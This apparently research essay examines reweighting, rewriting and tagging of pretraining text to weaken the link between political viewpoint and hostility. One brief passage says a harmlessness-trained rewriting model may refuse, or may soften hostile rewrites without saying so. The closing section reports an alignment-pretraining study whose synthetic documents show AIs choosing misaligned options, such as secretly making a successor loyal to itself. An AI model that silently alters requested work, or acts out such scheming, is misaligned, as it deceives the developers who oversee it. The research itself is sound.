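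Weights that depend only on conduct fail for the same reason, with viewpoint and conduct reversed. *DataFlex* (2026), which describes a framework for adjusting data during training, cites a formal account in which selecting documents and mixing sources are both special cases of reweighting. Selection uses weights of 0 and 1, and mixing gives every document from a source the same weight. Ordinary toxicity filters and political balancing are therefore forms of reweighting, as the independence weights are, but each uses only one of the two labels needed.

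### Differences between issues

Weights that work for the corpus as a whole can fail on particular subjects. For example, in Cao and colleagues' data from X, the overall odds ratio between left-leaning and right-leaning posts was about 0.86, so independence weights would multiply it by about 1.17 to bring it to 1. They would also multiply the ratio within each issue by 1.17. On immigration, the ratio would rise only from 0.39 to 0.46. On the economy, where there was hardly any association, it would move further from 1, from 1.08 to 1.26.

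The remedy is to calculate separate weights for each issue. This multiplies the number of combinations, including rare ones. Doing the same for venue, which may also link viewpoint to hostility, would multiply them again.

### Label errors

The weights make viewpoint independent of the hostility labels, but viewpoint can remain associated with actual hostility if the labels contain errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of hostile documents as civil and 10% of civil documents as hostile, at both viewpoints. After reweighting, the odds ratio calculated from the labels is exactly 1, but the true ratio has risen only from 0.375 to 0.67. With 20% errors, it rises only to 0.51. A developer who checked the result with the same classifier would measure a ratio of 1 in both cases and miss the remaining association.

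Classifier errors that differ by viewpoint can help or hurt reweighting. The classifier in the last section's example mistook the bluntness of B's civil authors for hostility, and it strengthened the link when used as a filter. When used for reweighting, it brings the true ratio to about 0.96, because it overestimates B's hostility and the weights overcorrect. If A's civil authors are the blunt ones instead, the same error rates bring the ratio to only 0.44. Since the better result depends on luck, it is safer to have people read a sample of documents from each viewpoint, estimate the error rates, and correct the weights for them.

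Reweighting also depends on accurate viewpoint labels. The labelling models in Ceron and colleagues' study missed many partisan news articles, especially left-leaning ones, and reweighting cannot correct for a partisan document labelled neutral.

### Register and other unlabelled cues

Even with perfect labels for viewpoint and hostility, reweighting on those labels would not account for register, such as whether a document is blunt or calm. Suppose that after reweighting, 30% of each viewpoint's documents are hostile and 90% of those hostile documents are blunt, but 60% of B's civil documents are blunt and only 20% of A's. Among blunt documents, 66% of A's and 39% of B's would then be hostile. Among calm documents, 5% of A's and 10% of B's would be. A model that has learned these proportions would show no link between viewpoint and hostility on average, but a blunt question would draw more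 hostility from an A character, and a calm question would draw more from a B character. This would matter for a bot instructed to match the tone of the post it is answering.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, found a similar gap between average and conditional independence in much simpler models. They applied the same weight formula, a common tool for making classifiers fairer, to 3,000 simulated datasets in which one group was somewhat more likely than another to have a medical condition. Weighting only about halved the difference in how often the models predicted the condition, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. The weights correct only the difference in overall rates, and the groups differed by more than that once the models' three other predictors were held fixed.

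Reweighting also pulled both groups towards the overall rate. When the group with more cases was the minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 31% to 37%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so anyone tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the increase. A language model has far more than three cues, and a capability benchmark is no better than overall accuracy at showing which viewpoint has become more hostile. Ionescu and colleagues did not model label errors or cues that stand in for group membership.

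Some evidence suggests that language models link register to politics internally. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found an internal direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic congressional text. Strengthening or removing it while the model wrote reversed some of the model's political stances, but also shifted its register and led it to fabricate authorities. Fabricating authorities is close to deception, so this result bears more directly on the link between viewpoint and antisocial traits than most interpretability work does. But models fabricate sources for many reasons, and pushing hard on any internal direction can degrade the output. The experiment also did not test how the association would respond to different training data.

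### Importance weighting and group robust optimisation

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives reason to doubt that reweighting training data has much effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after hundreds of passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared.

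The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training image correctly. Weights matter when a model has to accept some errors to avoid others, but such a network makes no errors on the training data. Its decision boundary therefore depends on where the examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extended the analysis to methods that change the weights during training.

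Removing examples, by contrast, had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports the same difference between reweighting and removal on photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender. Larger networks had a higher error rate on the worst-classified group when the data were reweighted, but a lower one when examples from the larger groups were discarded.

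Group robust optimisation is a more elaborate version of reweighting. The developer divides the data into groups and trains the model to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is currently highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on similar problems. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appeared against water and landbirds against land, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network scored 97% on average but 60% on its worst group, because it partly relied on the background.

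On the face photographs, the robust method at first changed nothing, because the network had already fitted every training example in every group. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or heavily penalised large weights. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group was 86% for birds and 88% for faces, and average accuracy was at most a few points lower than with ordinary training.

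Group robust optimisation has the wrong objective for weakening the link between viewpoint and trait. It is designed to make a model predict all groups about equally well, while the developer wants hostility to be equally common at each viewpoint. If rants are harder to predict than essays, the method would give more weight to rants regardless of their politics, and the link in the resulting mixture could be stronger or weaker.

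### Weighting in pretraining

The effect of document weights can fade when a network trains on a small dataset until it has fitted every example, but this concern mostly doesn't apply to pretraining. In the experiments with invented biographies, the models were trained on less than one full pass of the web text, as is common. No model can predict every next word of a web page, so training still involves tradeoffs between errors on different documents, and the weights still affect which errors are reduced most. The concern does apply to documents with a rare combination of viewpoint and trait if the developer repeats them many times.

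Recent evidence supports this. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. In two runs that differed only in the weight on the mathematics loss, doubling that weight raised the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 31.4% to 32.3%. They then added computer code to the mixture and used a rule that sets the weights automatically from each domain's loss. The average gain over five benchmarks grew from 5.9 points after 120 billion tokens to 7.8 points after 240 billion.

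The same work distinguishes weighting a document's loss from sampling the document more often. Doubling the loss and showing the document twice as often push the model in the same direction on average. But sampling more of one kind of text leaves less room for others, while weighting the loss leaves the training text unchanged. In the experiments, weighting gave better combinations of knowledge and mathematics than changing the mixture did, at least over the middle of the range. For political text, a developer could use weighting to keep every document in the training data and adjust only how much each one influences the model. Most of the results come from single runs, and the researchers did not check what happened to harmful content.

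Automatic rules like this one could also unintentionally change the link between viewpoint and trait. This rule gives less weight to domains that are hard to predict, while *DataFlex* describes one that gives more weight to harder examples. If one political side's hostile posts are harder to predict than the other's, either rule will change the link. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) discusses reweighting mainly as a way to improve models' ability and save compute, so developers who use reweighting are unlikely to be looking for such side effects.

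The closest pretraining experiment to the independence weights reweighted documents by topic and format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used small classifiers to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They chose a target share for each topic and each format, then sampled each of the 576 topic-format pairs in proportion to the product of its two shares. This applies the same independence assumption to real web text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 29 billion tokens sampled this way averaged 54.6% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the original mixture.

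The experiment shows that developers can label and resample two attributes at this scale without damaging ability. It doesn't show that independence itself improves a model, because the gain came from choosing useful topics and formats, and topic and format were nearly independent to begin with. When a topic-format pair ran out of documents, Wettig and colleagues used all that were available and sampled more from the other pairs, which left the rarest pairs short of their targets.

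A developer could also avoid extreme weights by starting with more text than the model will be trained on, as they did. They had about seven times as much text as they used. With that ratio of political text, the developer would have about 70 hostile A documents to draw on instead of 10, and would need to repeat each one only about twice.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

All of these schemes keep hostile text in the corpus, and the independence weights make some of it count more. The best argument that this might be useful comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that training on more toxic text gives a model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, so developers can then suppress toxicity more precisely.

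To make "clearer" exact, they define the entanglement of a feature. If each feature *i* has a direction v_i of length 1 in the model's activity, its entanglement is

E_i = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |v_i · v_j|

which is the greatest overlap between its direction and that of any other feature. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, so steering along it leaves them alone. A value of 1 means that it shares a line with another feature, and changing one changes the other. Some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions.

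They first tried this on a toy transformer with four dimensions. It learned sequences from three simple random processes with four states each, so it had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When one process supplied very little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the level of the other features.

In the main experiment, OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, was pretrained on C4 plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The amount of C4 stayed constant while 4chan's share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so no model lost clean data. Each version was trained twice from different random starting points.

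They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish toxic statements from benign ones using the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, and more heads had highly accurate probes. This supports the theory only indirectly, because a probe's accuracy measures how well a model represents toxicity, not how much that representation overlaps with others.

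As a practical test, Li and colleagues steered the model at three strengths, shifting the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity as it generated text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting that text.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
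|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model at nearly the same loss. Strong steering lowered its toxicity further but increased its loss more than the clean model's. The fairest comparison at high strength is therefore between the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering, because their losses were similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on the other prompts.

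A 10% share of 4chan data gave the lowest toxicity after steering. With larger shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The 10% model was also less toxic after ordinary post-training. After training on preferences between answers, it scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After training on example conversations, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

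Adding 4chan data barely changed the models' ability. On MMLU, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all of these models were weak, and differences of a point or so may be noise. Their average score on eight other tests stayed at 51% or 52%. This suggests that keeping toxic text does little harm to ability, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that removing it can reduce ability somewhat.

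The choice of 4chan seriously complicates using these results to study the link between viewpoint and traits. The posts come from its "politically incorrect" board, so they differ from C4 in politics and register as well as toxicity. The researchers didn't label viewpoint or try to separate these differences. The added posts may have taught the models a clearer concept of toxicity, of a particular political subculture, or of the two together. Steering away from that concept could then have changed the models' politics, but the researchers didn't test this by asking the models political questions before and after steering.

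The experiment may even have strengthened the link in the corpus. If the added posts mostly express one viewpoint, they act like extra hostile B documents, and adding 100 of those to the invented corpus lowers its odds ratio from 0.375 to 0.25. It is an open question whether the finished model can separate viewpoint and toxicity more easily, as the theory of entanglement would suggest, or less easily, as the corpus statistics would suggest. A better version of the experiment would add equal amounts of toxic text from both sides, then measure the overlap between the toxicity direction and a direction for political viewpoint.

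### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have reweighted pretraining text by both viewpoint and trait and then measured the link between them in the finished model. The evidence that loss weights work in pretraining comes from mathematics and code, and the evidence on sampling two attributes independently comes from topic and format. The toxicity experiment changed politics at the same time.

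A small test would take little compute. Each of the OLMo-1B runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors. A team could train one model on an unweighted corpus, one on a corpus balanced only by viewpoint, and one with the independence weights. A fourth model should use equally uneven weights assigned at random, to separate the effect of independence from that of a smaller effective sample. Training each model twice would take about 1,500 processor-hours.

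The team would then fine-tune each model on one side's civil answers about economics, as Graham and colleagues did, and count how often it insulted or deceived people on unrelated subjects. If the method works, the model with independence weights should be about equally hostile whichever side's answers it learned from, while the model balanced only by viewpoint should be more hostile after learning from one side than from the other. A model with a billion parameters may be too weak to show the effect clearly, so a null result at this size would be weak evidence.

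## Writing counterfactual versions of documents

Reweighting can only adjust the weights of documents already in a corpus, so it works poorly when one combination of viewpoint and hostility is rare. Counterfactual augmentation addresses this by adding altered copies of existing documents.

The developer labels the political documents by viewpoint and hostility and chooses which of the two to change. A language model then rewrites each document and is told to change nothing else. The developer compares the rewritten copies with the originals, discards any in which something else has changed, and trains on the originals and the remaining copies together. By Ceron and colleagues' count, adding one copy of every partisan document would make a pretraining corpus only about 5% larger.

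### Which attribute to change

The table shows what different rewrites do to the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, assuming that the rewriting model makes no mistakes.

| | Hostile A | Civil A | Hostile B | Civil B | Share hostile | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 100 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 30% | 0.375 |
| Add copies with viewpoint swapped | 300 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 30% | 1 |
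| Add copies with hostility swapped | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1 |
| Add civil copies of hostile documents | 100 | 500 | 200 | 500 | 23% | 0.5 |
| Replace 90% of hostile documents with civil versions | 10 | 490 | 20 | 480 | 3% | 0.49 |

Adding a copy of each document with the viewpoint swapped and the hostility kept removes the link between viewpoint and hostility. Copies of the 200 hostile B documents raise the number of hostile A documents from 100 to 300, and the other combinations even out in the same way. Overall hostility stays at 30%.

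Adding a copy of each document with the hostility swapped and the viewpoint kept also removes the link between the two, but it raises the hostile share of the corpus from 30% to 50%. The 700 civil documents each get a hostile copy, which brings the number of hostile documents from 300 out of 1,000 to 1,000 out of 2,000.

Most developers would probably prefer to rewrite only from hostile to civil. This lowers hostility, but it removes the link between viewpoint and hostility only if every hostile document is rewritten. Replacing 90% of the hostile documents brings the odds ratio to 0.49. Replacing 99%, as would happen if a classifier missed one hostile document in a hundred, brings it to just under 0.5, because twice as many of the remaining hostile documents express B as express A. Rewriting is still better than deleting the same documents. Given the thread of insults from the filtering example,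 the chance of a hostile reply would be 29% from an A character and 45% from a B character after rewriting, compared with 33% and 57% after deletion.

The viewpoint swap requires somebody to write 300 new hostile political documents. A model trained to be harmless may refuse, or may soften them without any indication. If every copy came out civil, the odds ratio would reach only 0.44. Filtering before swapping makes more sense. If the filter removes 90% of the hostile documents on both sides, only 30 are left for the swap to copy, and hostility ends up at about 4% for both viewpoints.

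### A worked pair

Suppose that a hostile B document argues for making employers check whether new workers may legally work:

> Make every boss check papers before he hires anyone, and fine him $10,000 for each worker he skips. I laid tile for twenty years until these leeches undercut me, and the gutless crooks who hired them got away with it.

A careful civil version changes two phrases:

> Make every boss check papers before he hires anyone, and fine him $10,000 for each worker he skips. I laid tile for twenty years until men without papers undercut me, and the contractors who hired them got away with it.

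The insults are gone, but the policy, the fine and the grievance are the same. The register is also the same, which matters because a model that sees only calm civil documents can learn that bluntness means hostility. Here is a careless version:

> Employers should be encouraged to verify the status of new hires, with reasonable penalties for repeat offenders. Undocumented workers make vital contributions, but some studies suggest they may lower wages in certain trades. A balanced approach would pair verification with a path to legal status.

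This version is civil, but it replaces the requirement with encouragement, the $10,000 fine with "reasonable penalties", and the tiler's own experience with "some studies" that it doesn't identify. The last sentence proposes a policy he never asked for and might well oppose. A labeller could easily mark the result as neutral, or as support for the other side.

Even changing "men without papers" to "undocumented workers" can carry political information. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared how ten models answered political questions worded in each side's preferred terms. The models' positions shifted between the two wordings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The shift was 1.14 points when the questions instead took one side's premise for granted. The study tested prompts, not training text, but its results suggest that models treat such terms as political cues.

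Careless rewriting can cancel the whole benefit. In the last row of the table, 180 B documents became civil. If 60 of them had switched to supporting A, the odds ratio would be 0.38 instead of 0.49 and B's share of the corpus would fall to 44%, almost exactly the result of deleting the documents.

Rewriting can't help with texts such as Grok's answer about camps, because a civil version would either argue politely for camps or argue for a different policy.

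### Swapping gender and sentiment

No published experiment seems to have swapped political viewpoints in pretraining text and then measured how strongly the model links viewpoint to antisocial traits. The closest work is on gender. Trhlik and colleagues cite research from 2018 onwards that swapped gendered words across a corpus. For example, a sentence about a male doctor would be paired with the same sentence about a female doctor.

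Other researchers used the idea to make classifiers more reliable. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes how people revised documents until the opposite label applied, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. They were allowed to make only the edits that the new label required. Classifiers trained on both versions seemed to rely less on irrelevant words and to do better on text from other sources.

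However, counterfactual edits help only with the features they change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows this mathematically for a simplified classifier. If several features of a text determine its label and the editors change only a few of them, the classifier learns to depend on those few and gives too little weight to the rest. It can then do worse on new text than a classifier trained without augmentation.

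A rewriting model that makes text civil only by deleting insults could cause the same problem. Insults would no longer correlate with viewpoint, but threats, contempt and lies still would. The rewrites therefore need to cover the different ways people are hostile, including polite ones.

Trhlik and colleagues tested gender swaps in the pretraining of their small BabyLM models. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of duplicate sentences, chosen at random. They compared models after equal numbers of training steps, so the models with larger corpora got no extra training.

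The swaps initially slowed the model's learning of grammar and general knowledge, but its final scores were close to the ordinary model's. Its preference for stereotypes stopped growing, while the control model's fell only slightly. The result held across four random starting points, so the balance the copies created seems to have mattered more than the added volume.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested a method in which a specially trained model rewrites passages in place, randomly changing the gender or race of the people mentioned. It changed 84.9% of passages, for example turning one about Catherine into one about Cameron. This method reduced bias more than the gender swaps did and slightly improved performance. They suggest that the rewriting added variety and may have fixed the word order of some poor sentences.

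The political equivalent would be to replace a random half of the documents with versions that take the other side. In the invented corpus, each viewpoint would then have about 150 hostile documents and 350 civil ones, the same counts that the independence weights gave, and the corpus would stay the same size. But flipping a political argument leaves far more room for error than flipping a gender, because it means replacing the claims, evidence and conclusion instead of mostly names and pronouns.

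### Rewriting toxic and harmful text

Rewriting toxic text worked less well in the same study. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rewrite the toxic and hateful sentences in the BabyLM corpus without changing their meaning. They discarded the few that it couldn't clean up. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell much less than when they deleted the sentences instead of rewriting them.

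They suspect that Llama brought its own style and biases into the corpus. Another possible explanation is the prompt. Many toxic sentences state a stereotype, and a model told to preserve the meaning will restate it politely. If so, a developer who removes the hostility from political documents but keeps their claims should expect prejudice to remain wherever it is part of the claim.

Rewriting was one part of a much larger change to the corpus in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025). The team scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 in a dozen formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Each rewrite had to include an explanation of why the material was sensitive, and each sentence had to be safe when read alone. These rewrites totaled over 100 billion tokens. The team turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into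 conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles about ethics based on those conversations.

One published example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption gives the place and date, describes the victims' bodies and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynching came from racism and that everyone deserves kindness. The new opening omits the place and date and adds the trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The rewrite also turns a plain historical record into an explanation for children, with a moral.

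The team pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusal training. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning. The nine ability tests cover reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and only TriviaQA tests factual recall.

| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average on nine ability tests | TriviaQA |
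|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
| With articles about ethics added as well | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Rewriting did better than deleting and did not lower the average score on the ability tests. TriviaQA scores fell by about two points, however, possibly because the rewriting lost some facts, as it did with the postcard. More than half of the total improvement in safety came from the refusals and the articles about ethics, which work by showing the model how to behave rather than by breaking an association.

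Maini and colleagues measured whether models help with harmful requests, and they didn't label political viewpoint. They also wanted the rewritten text to differ from the original in several ways. Their results are good evidence that developers can rewrite text on a large scale without making the models trained on it less capable, but weak evidence that a model can change a document's hostility without changing anything else.

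### What else rewriting models change

The main objection to the method is that a rewriting model adds its own style and politics to every copy. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They had three commercial models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, following an expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

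The students made small changes in many directions, while the models moved essays in the same direction, towards text unlike any of the human essays. The models did this even when told to make minimal edits. Those edits still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, so much of the personal voice disappeared.

The rewrites sometimes changed the argument as well. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, when asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the reasoning by writing "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

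A recognisable machine style could defeat the purpose of the copies. In the viewpoint swap, the odds ratio is 1 across all 2,000 documents, but it is still 0.375 in the 1,000 human originals and reverses to 2.67 in the 1,000 copies. A model that can tell the two styles apart could learn the original link for human prose and the opposite link for machine prose. It would then look unbiased on average but still show the original link when replying to real people on X.

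Political drift is harder to predict because studies disagree about its direction. According to *Directional Hallucinations* (2026), when four models answered questions about news articles, the sentences they made up were mostly left-leaning, whatever the leaning of the article. A model that pads out a document while rewriting it might also add mostly left-leaning sentences.

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to exaggerate the positions they are asked to argue. A model wrote an argument for a given position on a five-point scale, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and a second run of the same model read the argument and judged its position. Across 112 debate topics, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "agree" in only 14.7%, because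 moderate positions usually came out as strong ones.

Some of that drift comes from how the arguments were read rather than how they were written, and the models were composing new arguments instead of editing existing ones. Still, a viewpoint swap also requires a model to argue for a position at a given strength. If moderate documents produce strident copies, the corpus will lose moderate writing on both sides, which is some of the best evidence that a person can hold either view without being hostile.

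### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's training text

Musk's plan for Grok would have had a model rewrite far more than political documents. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes him saying that Grok would do the rewriting, "adding missing information and deleting errors". He also asked the public for "divisive facts", by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true.

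That September, he described the method at the All-In Summit. Grok would look at a page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite it accordingly (Fortune, 2025). He applied this to books and websites as well as Wikipedia, according to Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*.

The visible result is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero (2025), for PolitiFact, found that many entries were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia and that those parts that differed were often poorly sourced. There seems to be no public account of a Grok model trained on a corpus rewritten this way. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Grok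 5 was still unreleased in December 2026 and that Musk planned to train it on 25 years of SpaceX data.

Grokipedia shows that political viewpoint can shift when a model rewrites reference articles at scale. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a classifier to estimate how conservative or liberal the author of each sentence seemed. Grokipedia's version read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats.

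Exaggeration seems to explain this more than favouritism does. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative the politician was, the more conservative the author seemed on both sites, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians moved left, and those of the most conservative moved right. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also warn that their classifier can't tell an author who takes a side from one who describes a side in more detail. Even so, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern by a completely different method.

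Musk's plan also targets the claims in the corpus rather than the link between viewpoint and antisocial traits. Encyclopedia articles contain few insults, and correcting the articles would not change the hostile posts on forums and social media or any association between those posts and a viewpoint.

### Checking the copies

Models preserve the intended position somewhat better when they review their own drafts. Liu and colleagues told models to check each draft against that position and revise it if they didn't match. With this instruction and more time to reason, GPT-5.4 preserved the position 77.5% of the time, up from 59.3%, but it still got more than a fifth of cases wrong. Nothing else they tried helped much.

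A separate model could compare each copy with its original, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that even rewrites that kept a text's meaning changed models' judgments of political stance. An automatic check would therefore reject some good copies and pass some bad ones. People with different political views should read a sample from each viewpoint without knowing which texts are copies. The developer should also count rejections separately for each combination of viewpoint and hostility, since discarding more copies of one kind would restore part of the link between the two.

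The developer should test separately whether the copies differ in style from the originals. If a simple classifier can easily tell them apart, the model being trained probably can too. The developer could then have the rewriting model paraphrase every original without changing any attribute, and train on the paraphrase and the counterfactual copy instead of the human text. Both versions would share a style, so the model could no longer use style to tell which link between viewpoint and traits applies. The drawback is that the model would learn about politics almost entirely from machine-written text, which may leave it poorly prepared for the way people argue.

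## Labelling text and adding documents about the assistant

Filtering, reweighting and rewriting all change what a model learns about people. A developer could instead leave that information intact and either label text, so that the model can distinguish kinds of writing, or add documents that give the assistant a character of its own. If people who hold a certain view really are hostile more often, a model needs to learn this to predict their writing, whereas users mainly care how the assistant behaves.

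Adding documents about the assistant hardly changes the statistics of the corpus. Suppose a developer adds 100 documents showing an AI assistant arguing civilly, half for viewpoint A and half for B, to the invented corpus of 1,000. The odds ratio between viewpoint and hostility rises only from 0.375 to 0.39. But the assistant is never hostile when arguing for either viewpoint, so a model that learns it as a separate kind of speaker would find no link between viewpoint and hostility for that speaker. If the model instead treats the assistant as another person arguing for B, the link it learns will be almost the same as before.

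### Conditional training

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining through conditional training. The developer scores each piece of text, puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, and trains the model on the tagged text in the usual way. The model learns to write both kinds of text and to use the tag to predict which kind follows. When the model is in use, the developer starts the prompt with the "good" tag.

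Suppose a developer tagged the invented corpus by hostility alone. With perfect tags, a model that matched the corpus would never write hostile text after the civil tag. But the civil tag would also push the model towards A, just as rewarding civility alone does. Tagging viewpoint as well would solve this. The developer could then ask for civil text from B, and the model would have 300 examples to learn from.

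Tagging errors restore some of the link between viewpoint and hostility. If a classifier gives the wrong tag to 10% of hostile documents and 10% of civil ones, then 2.7% of the A documents tagged as civil are hostile, compared with 6.9% of the B documents. The odds ratio for hostility between A and B documents with the civil tag is 0.375, the same as after an even-handed filter. Tagging has an advantage over filtering because the model still trains on hostile text and can learn to recognise it.

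Maini and colleagues used a similar tag in Safety Pretraining. Their full method, which also tagged harmful text and steered the model away from it during generation, cut attack success to 8.4%, compared with 20.0% for the version without tags. Neither they nor Korbak and colleagues tagged political viewpoint, so their results show that a model can learn to separate kinds of text, but not that it can separate viewpoint from conduct.

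### Documents about how AI systems behave

A tag shows the model what kind of text comes next, but it doesn't give the assistant a character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents about AI systems can give it one. The web contains many accounts of AI systems that lie, seize power or kill people, from science fiction to technical papers on safety. A model trained on these accounts, and then told in its prompt that it is an AI assistant, may predict that it will behave the same way. Goedecke's worry about news reports of Grok's outbursts is a special case of this.

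The team pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model's corpus was unfiltered. For the second, the team used a keyword list to remove documents that named AI companies or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or that mentioned an AI or robot along with words such as "kills" or "deceives". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating documents it had kept. The other two corpora were unfiltered but included synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

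To create these documents, the researchers started from 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question gives an AI two options in a high-stakes situation. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For each question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI took the aligned option in a similar situation, and about as many in which it took the misaligned one. The documents imitated formats such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

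The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and measured how often it chose the misaligned option. They also used 1,503 held-out questions based on textbook chapters, for which they had created no documents. The post-training results in the table are for models given a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining corpus | Base model | Base model, held-out | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out |
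|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, so it may have had no settled idea of how an AI would act, rather than expecting AIs to be bad. The misaligned examples raised the rate to 51% and made no difference on the held-out questions. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by guessing, because the model would have to pick the aligned option consistently.

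Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both brought the base model to 4.2%. The held-out results suggest the model learned more than the scenarios in its documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form, so the held-out questions don't test the model on anything very different.

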